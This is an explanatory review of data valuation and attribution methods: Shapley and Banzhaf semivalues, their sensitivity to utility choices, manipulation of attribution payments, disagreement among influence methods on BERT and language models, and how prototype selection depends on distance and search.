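The weights depend only on subset size and add up to one over all subsets. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset that contains every point except $i$.

Suppose that the utility of three examples, in points of accuracy above an untrained model, is as follows.

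| Training data | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 30 | 28 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 38 | 42 |

C adds 16 points to an empty training set and 10 points to a set containing A, B or both. Its Shapley value is therefore $\frac{16}{3}+\frac{10}{6}+\frac{10}{6}+\frac{10}{3}=12$. The same calculation for each example and each set of weights gives these values.

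| | Weight, no other examples | Weight, each single example | Weight, both others | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

C comes last under Shapley and Banzhaf but first under leave-one-out, because A and B largely duplicate each other.

Shapley and Banzhaf can't disagree about the order of three examples. The gap between the values of $i$ and $j$ is

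$$\psi_i-\psi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\left(w_{|S|}+w_{|S|+1}\right)\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})\right],$$

and with three examples the sums of weights are all 1/2 under both. A fourth example can separate them. Suppose P scores 6 points more than Q when each is used alone, Q scores 4 more than P when either of the other two examples is present, and they tie when both are. Shapley then puts P ahead by 0.67, and Banzhaf puts Q ahead by 0.5.

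The weights differ much more in larger datasets. With 100 examples, Shapley gives each subset size 1% of the weight, while Banzhaf puts about 95% of its weight on subsets of 40 to 59 examples.

### Utilities that agree about the finished model

The utility function leaves even more room for choice than the weights. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) studied changes to the utility function that do not alter the model trained on the full dataset.

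One such change is in how small subsets are scored. They describe an analyst who fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 predictors to 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley value needs a score for those subsets too. The analyst could add a penalty that makes the regression solvable, or treat such subsets as worthless. OpenDataVal, a data valuation software package, ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

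Another change is to rescale the score. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but they can rank training examples differently. Suppose the root error is 10 with P alone and 8 with Q alone, and adding a third example, R, lowers these errors to 2 and 5. By root error, Q is ahead by 2 in the first comparison and P is ahead by 3 in the second, so P has the higher Shapley value. By squared error, Q is ahead by 36 and P by 21, so Q has the higher value.

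The third change is to the relative weight of errors. Diehl and Wilson scored classifiers by their true positive rate minus a multiple of their false positive rate. They let the multiple range from 1 to 1.5 because people seldom agree on exactly how much weight to give a false positive.

The experiments tested these changes on five datasets, three for classification and two for regression, most of them about medical or social outcomes. They used logistic regression for classification and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, for the regression datasets. For each example, they measured the gap between its best and worst results across the candidate utilities.

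On a credit dataset, changing the size below which subsets counted as worthless, up to a tenth of the data, could raise the median example's Shapley share of the total value by about five times the average share. For some examples the gain was about 15 times the average share. Random groups containing a tenth of the data could also gain or lose, so an analyst could favour a group of contributors as well as an individual. These are worst cases, calculated separately for each example or group, and no single change of utility would shift every share that far.

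Diehl and Wilson also found significant shifts in rank for the median example, though every dataset had some examples whose rank hardly moved. The treatment of small subsets affected Shapley rankings most and Banzhaf rankings very little, as their weights would suggest. Under the other two changes, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings.

Filtering was more stable. If a developer dropped the lowest-ranked 10% of examples, the choice of utility changed whether 2% to 5% of the dataset was kept or dropped. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each utility would drop 100, and the choice would affect 20 to 50 examples. More than half of those 100 would therefore be dropped under every utility tested. The choice of utility thus matters less to a developer who only wants to remove bad data than to a contributor whose income depends on the exact score.

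Leave-one-out avoids two of the three problems because it never uses small subsets and rescaling the score can't change its ranking. But it still undervalues near-duplicates, and its rankings vary with the random seed. Shapley rankings can vary almost as much. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, compared values from five training runs of a neural network on CIFAR-10 and found an average Spearman correlation of about 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

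### How far a ranking moves when the utility changes

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, developed a way to measure this sensitivity. Semivalues are linear in the utility, so if the utility is a mix of two measures, $\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2$, an example's value is the same mix of its values under $u_1$ and $u_2$. Tamine and colleagues plot each example as a point with those two values as its coordinates, and call the resulting cloud the dataset's spatial signature. The ranking under any mix is the order of the points along the direction $(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$, and changing the mix rotates that direction.

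If the points lie on one line through the origin, their order stays the same until the direction turns past perpendicular to the line, and then it reverses completely. If the points are spread out, even a small turn swaps some pairs. The robustness score $R_p$ is the average angle the direction must turn before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by 45 degrees, which is the average for points on a line. With 100 examples, 500 swaps lower Kendall's tau from 1 to about 0.8.

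For binary classifiers, the two coordinates come from the rate of true positives and the rate of positive predictions. Accuracy is an exact linear function of these two rates. F1, a common score that ignores correct negative predictions, is a ratio, so a linear approximation replaces it here.

They also compared rankings under accuracy and F1 directly. They trained logistic regressions on 100 examples from each of eight public datasets. They used the same subsets, training procedure and test cases for both measures, so only the choice of measure could affect the ranking.

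| Dataset | Tau, Shapley | Tau, Banzhaf | $R_{500}$, Shapley | $R_{500}$, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

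On the credit data, accuracy and F1 put nearly three-quarters of the pairs in opposite orders under Shapley (tau = −0.47). The direction had to turn by less than 4 degrees on average to swap 500 pairs, compared with about 37 degrees under Banzhaf. Tamine and colleagues attribute Banzhaf's advantage to its weights. On the Titanic data, marginal contributions to the two rates were most closely aligned for medium-sized subsets, which receive nearly all of Banzhaf's weight.

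The advantage doesn't extend to every measure. Under Banzhaf, the correlation between accuracy and log-loss ranged from −0.53 on the CPU data to 0.38 on the credit data. Log-loss scores the predicted probabilities rather than the yes-or-no answers. It doesn't fit the two-rate picture, so the robustness score doesn't reflect this variation.

It is less clear how much the lists that users see would change. Some of the overlaps that Tamine and colleagues report don't fit their correlations. On the breast data, the top halves of the two Shapley rankings share only 45% of their members. Unless many examples were tied, that would limit tau to about 0.7, but they report 0.95.

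Some datasets are less sensitive. For regressions on house prices in Ames, Iowa, mixes of squared and absolute error gave an $R_{500}$ of 0.99 under every semivalue tested. Changing the learning algorithm from logistic regression to a small neural network also had a milder effect than changing the measure. For Shapley, the average Spearman correlations were between 0.62 and 0.82 on the four datasets tested.

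### People with a stake in the scores

Analysts have no principled way to make such a choice, and a dishonest one can pick whichever option gives the result they want. Diehl and Wilson prove that finding the utility that most favours a chosen group often takes little more computation than a single valuation. Each candidate utility is defensible by itself, so the final report may not show that the analyst tried others.

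Even the decision about who counts as a contributor can change how much each one is paid. Lee, Liu and colleagues, in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, warn of "shell company attacks", in which a supplier splits its data among several names. In the three-example game above, a company that owns A and B and counts as one contributor has a Shapley value of 29. If it registers A and B under separate names, the data, the model and its accuracy stay the same, but the two names receive 16 and 14, a total of 30, and C's owner drops from 13 to 12.

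Other kinds of manipulation change the model or the data. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) experiment with a setting where the party that trains the model also calculates the influence scores. For three image datasets, they tried to move randomly chosen training images to the top of the influence ranking by adjusting a simple classifier. They succeeded with 64% to 88% of the images and lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. They also prove that there are examples whose influence nobody can manipulate this way, and that an auditor could detect cruder cheating, such as making up the scores.

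Suppliers can also raise their own scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that imperceptible changes to a supplier's data could raise its payment to between 185% and 643% of the original amount. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which ten participants keep their data private and share only updates to a common model. By changing what it contributed, the participant with the lowest Shapley-based score could rise to between second and seventh place. In one setting, its share of the credit grew from 5.5% to 16.8%. The common model's accuracy usually changed by only a few points, but in one case it rose by seven, so some of the extra credit may have been deserved.

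Researchers and several businesses have proposed paying authors according to how much their work influences each output of a language model. The company that pays them may therefore want lower influence scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested such a scheme on a small model trained on 20 books, 15 of which earned their authors a share. At first the authors received 72 cents of each dollar, roughly in proportion to the number of books. After further training of the kind companies routinely do, they received 26 cents if TRAK assigned the credit and 60 cents if LoGra did. A company could do this without knowing the attribution method or breaking the scheme's rules.

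Keating and colleagues argue that the company still gets the full value of the authors' work, because another language model recognised the authors' styles in the output more often than before. But the company's model became less accurate at predicting the next word fragment in unseen passages by these authors, dropping from 68% to 48%, so it had lost some of what it learned from them. In a milder version, accuracy fell to 61%, and the authors' share fell by only 7% to 9%.

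These experiments differ from a biased choice of utility because they change the model itself, and the new ranking may correctly describe the changed model. As in Diehl and Wilson's results, though, payments can change far more than the model's performance does.

### What the axioms settle

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that its weights are not arbitrary, because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. As Wang and Jia present them, an example that always adds the same amount to the utility receives that amount as its value, and examples that always contribute equally receive equal values. If the utility is a weighted sum of two other utilities, each example's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two. Finally, the values of all the examples add up to the utility of the full dataset.

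The last axiom, efficiency, makes sense when there is a fixed sum to divide. It matters much less to a developer who wants to find mislabelled images, since only their ranking counts and accuracy doesn't have to be shared out like money. Without this axiom, the others allow any semivalue, including Banzhaf and leave-one-out, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Wang and Jia propose robustness to noise in the utility, and prove that Banzhaf is the most robust semivalue by their worst-case measure. An analyst can therefore defend either Shapley or Banzhaf from reasonable principles.

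The axioms also take the utility as given. They don't determine whether to use accuracy or F1, or what value to assign to a model trained on three examples. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that data values are relative to both the utility and the weights.

### Whether a stated purpose is enough

Stating the purpose rules out some utilities. If a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat, its utility should weigh missed cases against needless treatment, which rules out plain accuracy unless the two errors are equally bad. But the hospital may know only roughly how bad each error is, and even a modest range of weights was enough to shift ranks in Diehl and Wilson's tests. The purpose also gives little guidance on the utility of small subsets, since no hospital would use a model trained on three patients.

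A semivalue may fail to serve even a precisely defined purpose. If the purpose is to choose the best subset of data for training, the obvious utility is the trained model's accuracy on the task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, showed that without restrictions on the utility, choosing examples by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random. They also showed that this method is optimal for a class of utilities in which each example adds a fixed amount to a total and the utility increases with that total.

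For these utilities, much of the arbitrariness disappears. If $i$ adds more than $j$, then $U(S\cup\{i\})$ exceeds $U(S\cup\{j\})$ for every subset $S$, so by the formula for the gap between two values, every semivalue ranks $i$ above $j$. Rescaling the score with an increasing function doesn't change this ranking. The choice of weights therefore matters only where this guarantee doesn't apply. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by breaking a complex utility into simpler ones for which Shapley values are informative.

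### Reporting robustness

Analysts can also measure how much their choices matter and publish the result. Nearly all the computation in a valuation goes into training models on many subsets, and calculating $R_p$ afterwards adds almost none. Tamine and colleagues suggest using $R_p$ to decide whether a dataset is suitable for valuation. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) argues for greater openness about data values and finds that even Banzhaf rankings can be unstable.

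A robustness score still depends on which utilities it includes. $R_p$ averages over every direction in the plane, including indefensible mixes that reward a classifier for missing true positives. This may be why similar scores can accompany very different results in practice. $R_{500}$ is 0.22 for Shapley on the breast data and 0.19 for Banzhaf on the Pol data, but the correlation between accuracy and F1 is 0.95 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

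An analyst also can't tell from a low score which ranking to use. A developer can respond by leaving the data alone, but a company that owes its contributors money has to pay somebody. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on the utility, that analysts record how they chose it, or that regulators limit the acceptable choices in each field. Agreeing before anyone has seen the values would stop an analyst from picking the utility that favours a friend. It would not have helped the authors in Keating and colleagues' experiment, because the company there couldn't control the attribution method and changed the model instead.

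## How far influence methods disagree about the same model

Influence methods applied to the same trained model produce rankings that range from nearly identical to unrelated. Because the model is the same, the training seed can't explain the disagreement.

### Early results on BERT

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). For 100 test examples, they scored the same 500 training examples with each of eight methods and averaged the Spearman correlations between methods. Three methods measured similarity in the model's last hidden layer, by Euclidean distance, dot product or cosine. A fourth used representer points. The other four used gradients, with or without the Hessian and with or without normalisation for gradient size.

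| | Not normalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Hessian | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
| With the Hessian | Influence function | Relative influence |

The two methods in each column gave similar rankings, so including the Hessian made little difference. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' logistic regression, where including the Hessian produced an almost unrelated ranking. The solver may explain the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used an iterative solver with a large scaling factor to help it converge, which makes its steps small. Unless such a solver runs for a long time, its result stays close to the plain gradient, as it would with heavy damping. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that curvature doesn't matter.

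Similarity and gradient methods agreed only modestly. Some agreement is expected, because for the last layer of a two-class model the gradient dot product is proportional to the dot product of the two examples' features, multiplied by the model's error on each. The errors have the same sign if the labels match and opposite signs otherwise, so a training sentence that closely resembles the test sentence but has the opposite label can rank near the top by similarity and near the bottom by gradient. Similarity computed with features from a separate sentence encoder, which was not fine-tuned on the task, had very small correlations with all the other methods.

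Another experiment used the training sentences themselves as test cases. On SST-2, Euclidean distance always ranked the sentence itself first. Relative influence did so for 95.8% of sentences, but the influence function for only 0.01%, or about one of the 6,920. A few training sentences had such large gradients that they topped the influence function's list for any target. So on these test cases, relative influence nearly always ranked the same sentence first as Euclidean distance did, and almost never the same one as the ordinary influence function.

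### Different lists with similar effects

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed each method's top training examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell on average over 50 test examples.

| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
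| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

Removing 500 examples from SST-2 lowered the probability by 0.540 when the examples were selected by Euclidean distance and by 0.526 when they were selected by the influence function. The effects were almost the same even though the two methods ranked the training data differently.

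Redundant training data can produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,920 training sentences support a prediction equally well. Two methods rank these sentences above the others, but their orders are otherwise unrelated. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is only 0.37. The top-500 lists share about half their sentences, and removing either list takes away half the support for the prediction. But the top-ten lists share only 0.1 sentences on average, so a user who sees ten examples from each method will usually see 20 different sentences.

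Probabilities also can't fall below zero. After an average fall of 0.54, the class the model originally predicted has an average probability of at most 0.46, so many predictions must have flipped. A better choice of examples then can't lower the probability much further, so the test can no longer distinguish well between the methods.

The effects differed more in the other settings. With 50 examples removed from SST-2, Euclidean distance did no better than random removal. On MNLI, similarity had the larger effect when 50 examples were removed, and the two unnormalised gradient methods in the table had the larger effect when 500 were removed. The close match on SST-2 is therefore weak evidence about the five or ten examples that an explanation would show.

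### Word overlap and influence in language models

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared the top of the rankings produced by two methods. They had six small language models complete 100 prompts, then ranked 100,000 web documents twice for each prompt and response. One ranking used BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other used an influence function with the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian.

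For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average, far more than the 0.1% expected by chance, but most documents still differed. The influence ranking used absolute scores, so a shared document could have made the response either more or less likely.

Agreement varied widely between prompts. The top three documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include..." but had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice...". The renewable energy prompt has a definite topic with its own vocabulary, which may be why word overlap found much the same documents as influence. For "To open the locked door, you'll need...", BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. The influence function ranked it 9,772nd.

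Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to draw up a shortlist and then ranking the shortlist by influence, because BM25 takes far less computation. In support, they note that 34% of BM25's top 100 were among the top 1,000 by influence, while only 28% of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. But the second figure is what matters for a shortlist. A BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would omit 72 of the 100 most influential ones, and even a shortlist of 20,000, a fifth of the collection, would omit about 35. Users could easily mistake the final list, which would contain documents with both shared words and high influence, for a list of the most influential documents overall.

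A better approximation of the Hessian brought the influence ranking closer to BM25's. With plain gradients, the overlap with BM25 was only 1%, so at least 10 of EK-FAC's top 100 documents must have been missing from the plain-gradient list. Here, unlike in the BERT experiment, curvature did change the top of the ranking. One possible reason for the greater overlap is that the inverse Hessian gives less weight to gradient directions that many training documents share, much as BM25 gives less weight to common words.

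### Twelve methods on the same language models

Schoenegger and Roth made a broader comparison, with 12 methods that draw on four sources of information.

| Source | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw; scaled to equal length; adjusted as in the Adam optimiser; adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| The model's internal states | Final-layer state of the last token; average of the final-layer states; summary of attention patterns |
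| Outside embedding models | Two general-purpose text encoders |
| Word overlap | BM25; Jaccard similarity; TF-IDF, a word count that favours rare words |

They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: mathematics, code, reading comprehension, tracing facts to their sources, and a general mixture of instructions. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents. The word-overlap methods treated two documents as similar if both shared words with the same other documents.

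Methods from different sources agreed little. For example, the rank correlation between gradient methods and outside encoders was negligible. Methods from the same source agreed more, although only the two outside encoders consistently had high rank correlations with each other. The correlations were considerably lower than those for BERT.

Agreement was low across models and tasks. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a statistical model to the Spearman correlations, and the pair of methods being compared accounted for nearly all the variation it explained. Leaving out the task reduced the explained share of the variation by about 0.02 percentage points, and leaving out the base model reduced it by about 0.01.

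They also used fine-tuned versions of one base model, Olmo 3, to look for the documents on which two methods' top-five lists overlapped most and least. The table shows the highest overlaps between raw gradients and one method from each of the other sources.

| Task | BM25 | Outside encoder | Last-token state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact tracing | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mathematics | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
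| Code | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Instruction mixture | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Even in the best case, BM25 and raw gradients usually shared only one document. This seems to be partly because many of the training prompts come from templates, such as an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, and BM25 often matched documents on the template. Gradients and internal states often grouped documents by the kind of response instead. For example, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

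### Pairwise prediction and reversed rankings

In Schoenegger and Roth's test of pairwise prediction, raw and Hessian-adjusted gradients did surprisingly well despite a negligible rank correlation between them. They conclude that one method can substitute for another even when their rank correlation is low.

But the test counts a reversed order as agreement, because its regression can fit a negative weight. If $\tau$ is Kendall's tau for one test case, the average over test cases is roughly

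$$\text{average accuracy}\approx\frac{1+\text{average of }|\tau|}{2}.$$

High accuracy with an average tau near zero means that the two methods rank the documents in broadly opposite orders for many test cases.

Such reversals can happen without any error. For example, suppose three documents have gradients (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second.

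| Test gradient | Dot products | Influence-function scores | Tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4, 8, 12 | 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 | 1 | 100% |
| (3, −1) | 2, 4, 6 | −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 | −1 | 100% |

The average tau is zero and the accuracy is perfect, but for the second test case, the most helpful document by dot product is the most harmful by influence function.

A difference in sign may be a simpler explanation. Schoenegger and Roth's formula for the influence function has a minus sign, which gives helpful documents negative scores, but a helpful document has a positive gradient dot product. If Schoenegger and Roth compared the scores as written, the two rankings would be reversed for nearly every test case. The average correlation would then be strongly negative, and "negligible" would have to mean only "no positive agreement".

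Two details make this plausible. Their approximate inverse Hessian subtracts from each gradient an average of its projections onto the training gradients. Unless one direction accounts for most of the training gradients, this largely preserves the order of the scores, apart from the sign. They also found that the adjusted and unadjusted gradients were very similar in overall structure. The signs of the fitted weights would show whether the reversals affected nearly all test cases or only some.

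The formula for average accuracy also makes the other results easier to interpret.

| Pair of methods | Accuracy | Implied average $\lvert\tau\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same source (the only pairs consistently above 0.75) | Above 0.75 | Above 0.5 |
| Word overlap and outside encoders | Above 0.65 | Above 0.3 |
| Other pairs from different sources | At most 0.65 | About 0.3 or less |
| Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients, instruction mixture | 0.56 | 0.12 |

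The last row is an exception to the general agreement within a source. On the other four tasks, accuracy for the same pair was 11 to 20 percentage points higher.

The test is also a poor way to judge whether a method that needs little compute can replace one that needs more. For every test case, the regression learns from 1,600 pairs of documents that the second method has already ranked. Someone who wanted to avoid running the second method wouldn't have those rankings, and would need at least a few of them to tell whether to reverse the first method's order.

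### Tree ensembles

Similarity and influence can agree much better in other kinds of model. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) studied models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It applied eight methods to tabular data, such as credit records and concrete strength, and averaged the correlations over 100 test examples per dataset.

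Four methods produced similar rankings: a version of TracIn, a simplified influence function, a version of representer points, and a similarity score. This score measures how often two examples fall in the same leaf of a tree, giving more weight to leaves with few examples. It is positive if their labels match and negative if they don't. It thus uses the model's own representation and the training label, which BM25 does not. This may be why it agreed with the influence methods, although tabular data and tree models differ from text and language models in many other ways.

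Leave-one-out retraining didn't correlate highly with any other method. Brophy and colleagues traced the difference to a single assumption, that the structure of the trees stays fixed, by comparing leave-one-out retraining with a method that also removes one example and recalculates the model but keeps every tree's branches the same. With full retraining, removing one example can change where a tree splits the data, which alters predictions for many unrelated cases. The four clustered methods all ignore these changes.

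Leave-one-out correctly identified the single most influential example, as it does by definition. But removing its top two examples together raised the test loss less, on average, than removing the first alone, because their effects partly cancelled. The ranking was therefore accurate for individual examples but misleading as a joint explanation of a prediction.

### Repeatability and agreement between methods

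A method can give nearly the same ranking every time and still disagree with another equally repeatable method. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distinguish repeatability from agreement. They studied a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many artificial tables and then makes predictions about real ones, and trained it on a fixed set of 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it hid some values or added a shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer.

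Repeatability here is the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different seeds and checkpoints. It was also measured for the ranking of features, after averaging the scores of all tasks with the same recorded feature, such as a shortcut.

| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
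| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping can help because similar tasks can replace each other. If two tasks of the same origin score 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in the next, their order reverses but their average stays at 0.5. The improvement here was small, and the two columns are not strictly comparable. There are far fewer features than tasks, so chance affects the grouped figures more. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation is about 0.33 with ten items and 0.014 with 5,000.

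Repeatability limits how much two methods can agree when researchers apply them to separately trained models. If the influence function and TracIn measured the same thing, and their scores varied independently between runs, the correlation between them would be about $\sqrt{0.85\times0.80}=0.82$. A much lower correlation would suggest that they measure different things. When both methods use the same trained model, the limit is higher, because some of the variation between runs affects both in the same way.

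When Bouadi and colleagues traced the model's behaviour on data with shortcuts, TracIn was better at finding training tasks with shortcuts, but the influence function was better at finding which of those tasks mattered most. Tasks with shortcuts were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole training set, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. The researchers also ranked only the tasks with shortcuts and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Compared with removing random tasks with shortcuts, removing the influence function's choices lowered ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by an extra 0.030, while removing TracIn's lowered it by an extra 0.023. Averaging the scores of all tasks with the same origin would hide this second difference.

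## How far prototypes depend on the distance and the selection algorithm

An influence score estimates an effect that retraining could, at least in principle, measure, but prototypes have no such reference. A prototype is whichever example does best under a chosen objective, so changing the distance can change which example is correct. The search for the best set is also usually approximate, so two searches that use the same distance can return different examples.

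### One prototype for five numbers

Suppose we want to choose one of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 to represent all five. The table gives each candidate's total distance to the other four, where lower is better. It also gives each candidate's total similarity, where higher is better, using a Gaussian kernel in which two numbers a distance $d$ apart have similarity $\exp(-d^2)$.

| Candidate | Absolute distance | Squared distance | Gaussian similarity |
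|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 190 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 17 | 155 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 16 | 130 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 18 | 110 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 45 | 515 | 0.00 |

The prototype is 2, the median, under absolute distance and 4, the mean, under squared distance. Under the Gaussian kernel it is 1, because the kernel gives almost no weight to pairs of numbers more than one apart and 1 has a close neighbour on each side.

The table uses the kernel $\exp(-d^2/b^2)$ with bandwidth $b=1$. The best prototype is 1 for $b$ up to about 2.8, 2 for $b$ between about 2.8 and about 11.5, and 4 for larger $b$. When $b$ is very large, the kernel is close to $1-d^2/b^2$, so the number with the lowest total squared distance has the highest total similarity. An analyst can therefore get any of the three answers by changing only the bandwidth.

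The distance also affects how a prototype changes when the data change. If we drop 13 from the list, the prototype under squared distance changes from 4 to 2, but the prototype under the narrow kernel is still 1.

### Objectives for several prototypes

The k-medoids objective extends the medoid to a set $P$ of $k$ prototypes. It adds up the distance from each data point to its nearest prototype:

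$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{x}\min_{p\in P}d(x,p).$$

Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, reach a similar objective from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. They put a weight on each prototype and ask how cheaply one could move those weights to match the data. The weights are free to vary, so the cheapest plan serves every data point from its nearest prototype. With $q_j$ for the importance of data point $j$ and $c_{ij}$ for the cost of moving weight from candidate $i$ to it, the score of a set is

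$$f(P)=\sum_j q_j\max_{i\in P}(\beta-c_{ij}),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant larger than any cost. A prototype's weight is the total importance of the points it serves. SPOT can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. If the two datasets are the same and all points count equally, it has the same solution as k-medoids.

Two other methods compare averages instead of covering each point. They use the feature vector $\phi(x)$ that a kernel implies for each example $x$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average feature vector of the data and the weighted sum of the prototypes' feature vectors. Minimising its square is equivalent to maximising

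$$\mu^\top w-\tfrac12\,w^\top K\,w,$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu_j$ is candidate $j$'s average similarity to the data, and $K$ holds the similarities between candidates. The first term rewards typical examples, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble one another. MMD-critic, the method of Kim and colleagues, gives each of $k$ prototypes a weight of $1/k$. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the weights take any value that isn't negative and report them as each prototype's importance.

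These are the best sets for the five numbers under each objective.

| Objective | Distance or kernel | One prototype | Two prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids or SPOT | Absolute distance | 2 | 2 and 13, tied with 1 and 13 |
| k-medoids or SPOT | Squared distance | 4 | 2 and 13 |
| MMD, equal weights | Gaussian, $b=1$ | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| MMD, equal weights | Very wide Gaussian | 4 | 2 and 4 |

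With two prototypes, k-medoids always includes 13, because no other number is close enough to represent it well. MMD leaves it out in both cases. As the kernel gets wider, MMD comes to depend only on the difference between means. The data have a mean of 4, and 2 and 4 are the pair whose mean is closest to that. A user would learn from k-medoids that the data contain an extreme value, but not from MMD.

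The choice of prototypes also depends on how many are requested. Under squared distance, the best single prototype is 4, but the best pair doesn't include 4. Requesting one more prototype can therefore replace an earlier one, whereas a longer list of influential instances normally extends the shorter one.

ProtoDash selects prototypes one at a time. With $b=1$, the average similarities of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 to the data, including each point's similarity to itself, are 0.28, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. The method first selects 1 and gives it a weight of 0.35. It then lowers every other candidate's score by that weight times the candidate's similarity to 1. The scores of 0 and 2 fall to 0.15, while those of 4 and 13 stay at 0.204 and 0.200, so the method selects 4 next and gives it a weight of 0.20.

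MMD-critic would select the same two numbers but weight them equally. With 2 and 13 as prototypes, SPOT would give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because 2 is the nearest prototype for four of the five numbers. The weights therefore depend on the method, as the examples do.

### Same distance, different search

Finding the best set of prototypes generally takes too much computation, so most methods use a shortcut. The next table varies only the method of searching for two prototypes, with the squared distance and the k-medoids objective held fixed.

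| Search | Result | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 2 and 13 | 9 |
| Add the best number, then the best partner for it | 4 and 13 | 29 |
| Take the two best single numbers together | 2 and 4 | 86 |
| Alternate, starting from 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 83 |

Adding one number at a time selects 4 first, because 4 is the best single prototype, and then always keeps it. The alternating search assigns each number to its nearest prototype and then looks for a better centre in each group. Starting from 1 and 4, the groups are {0, 1, 2} and {4, 13}. Neither group has a better centre, so the search stops. If the search had started from 2 and 13, which is the best pair, it would have stayed there.

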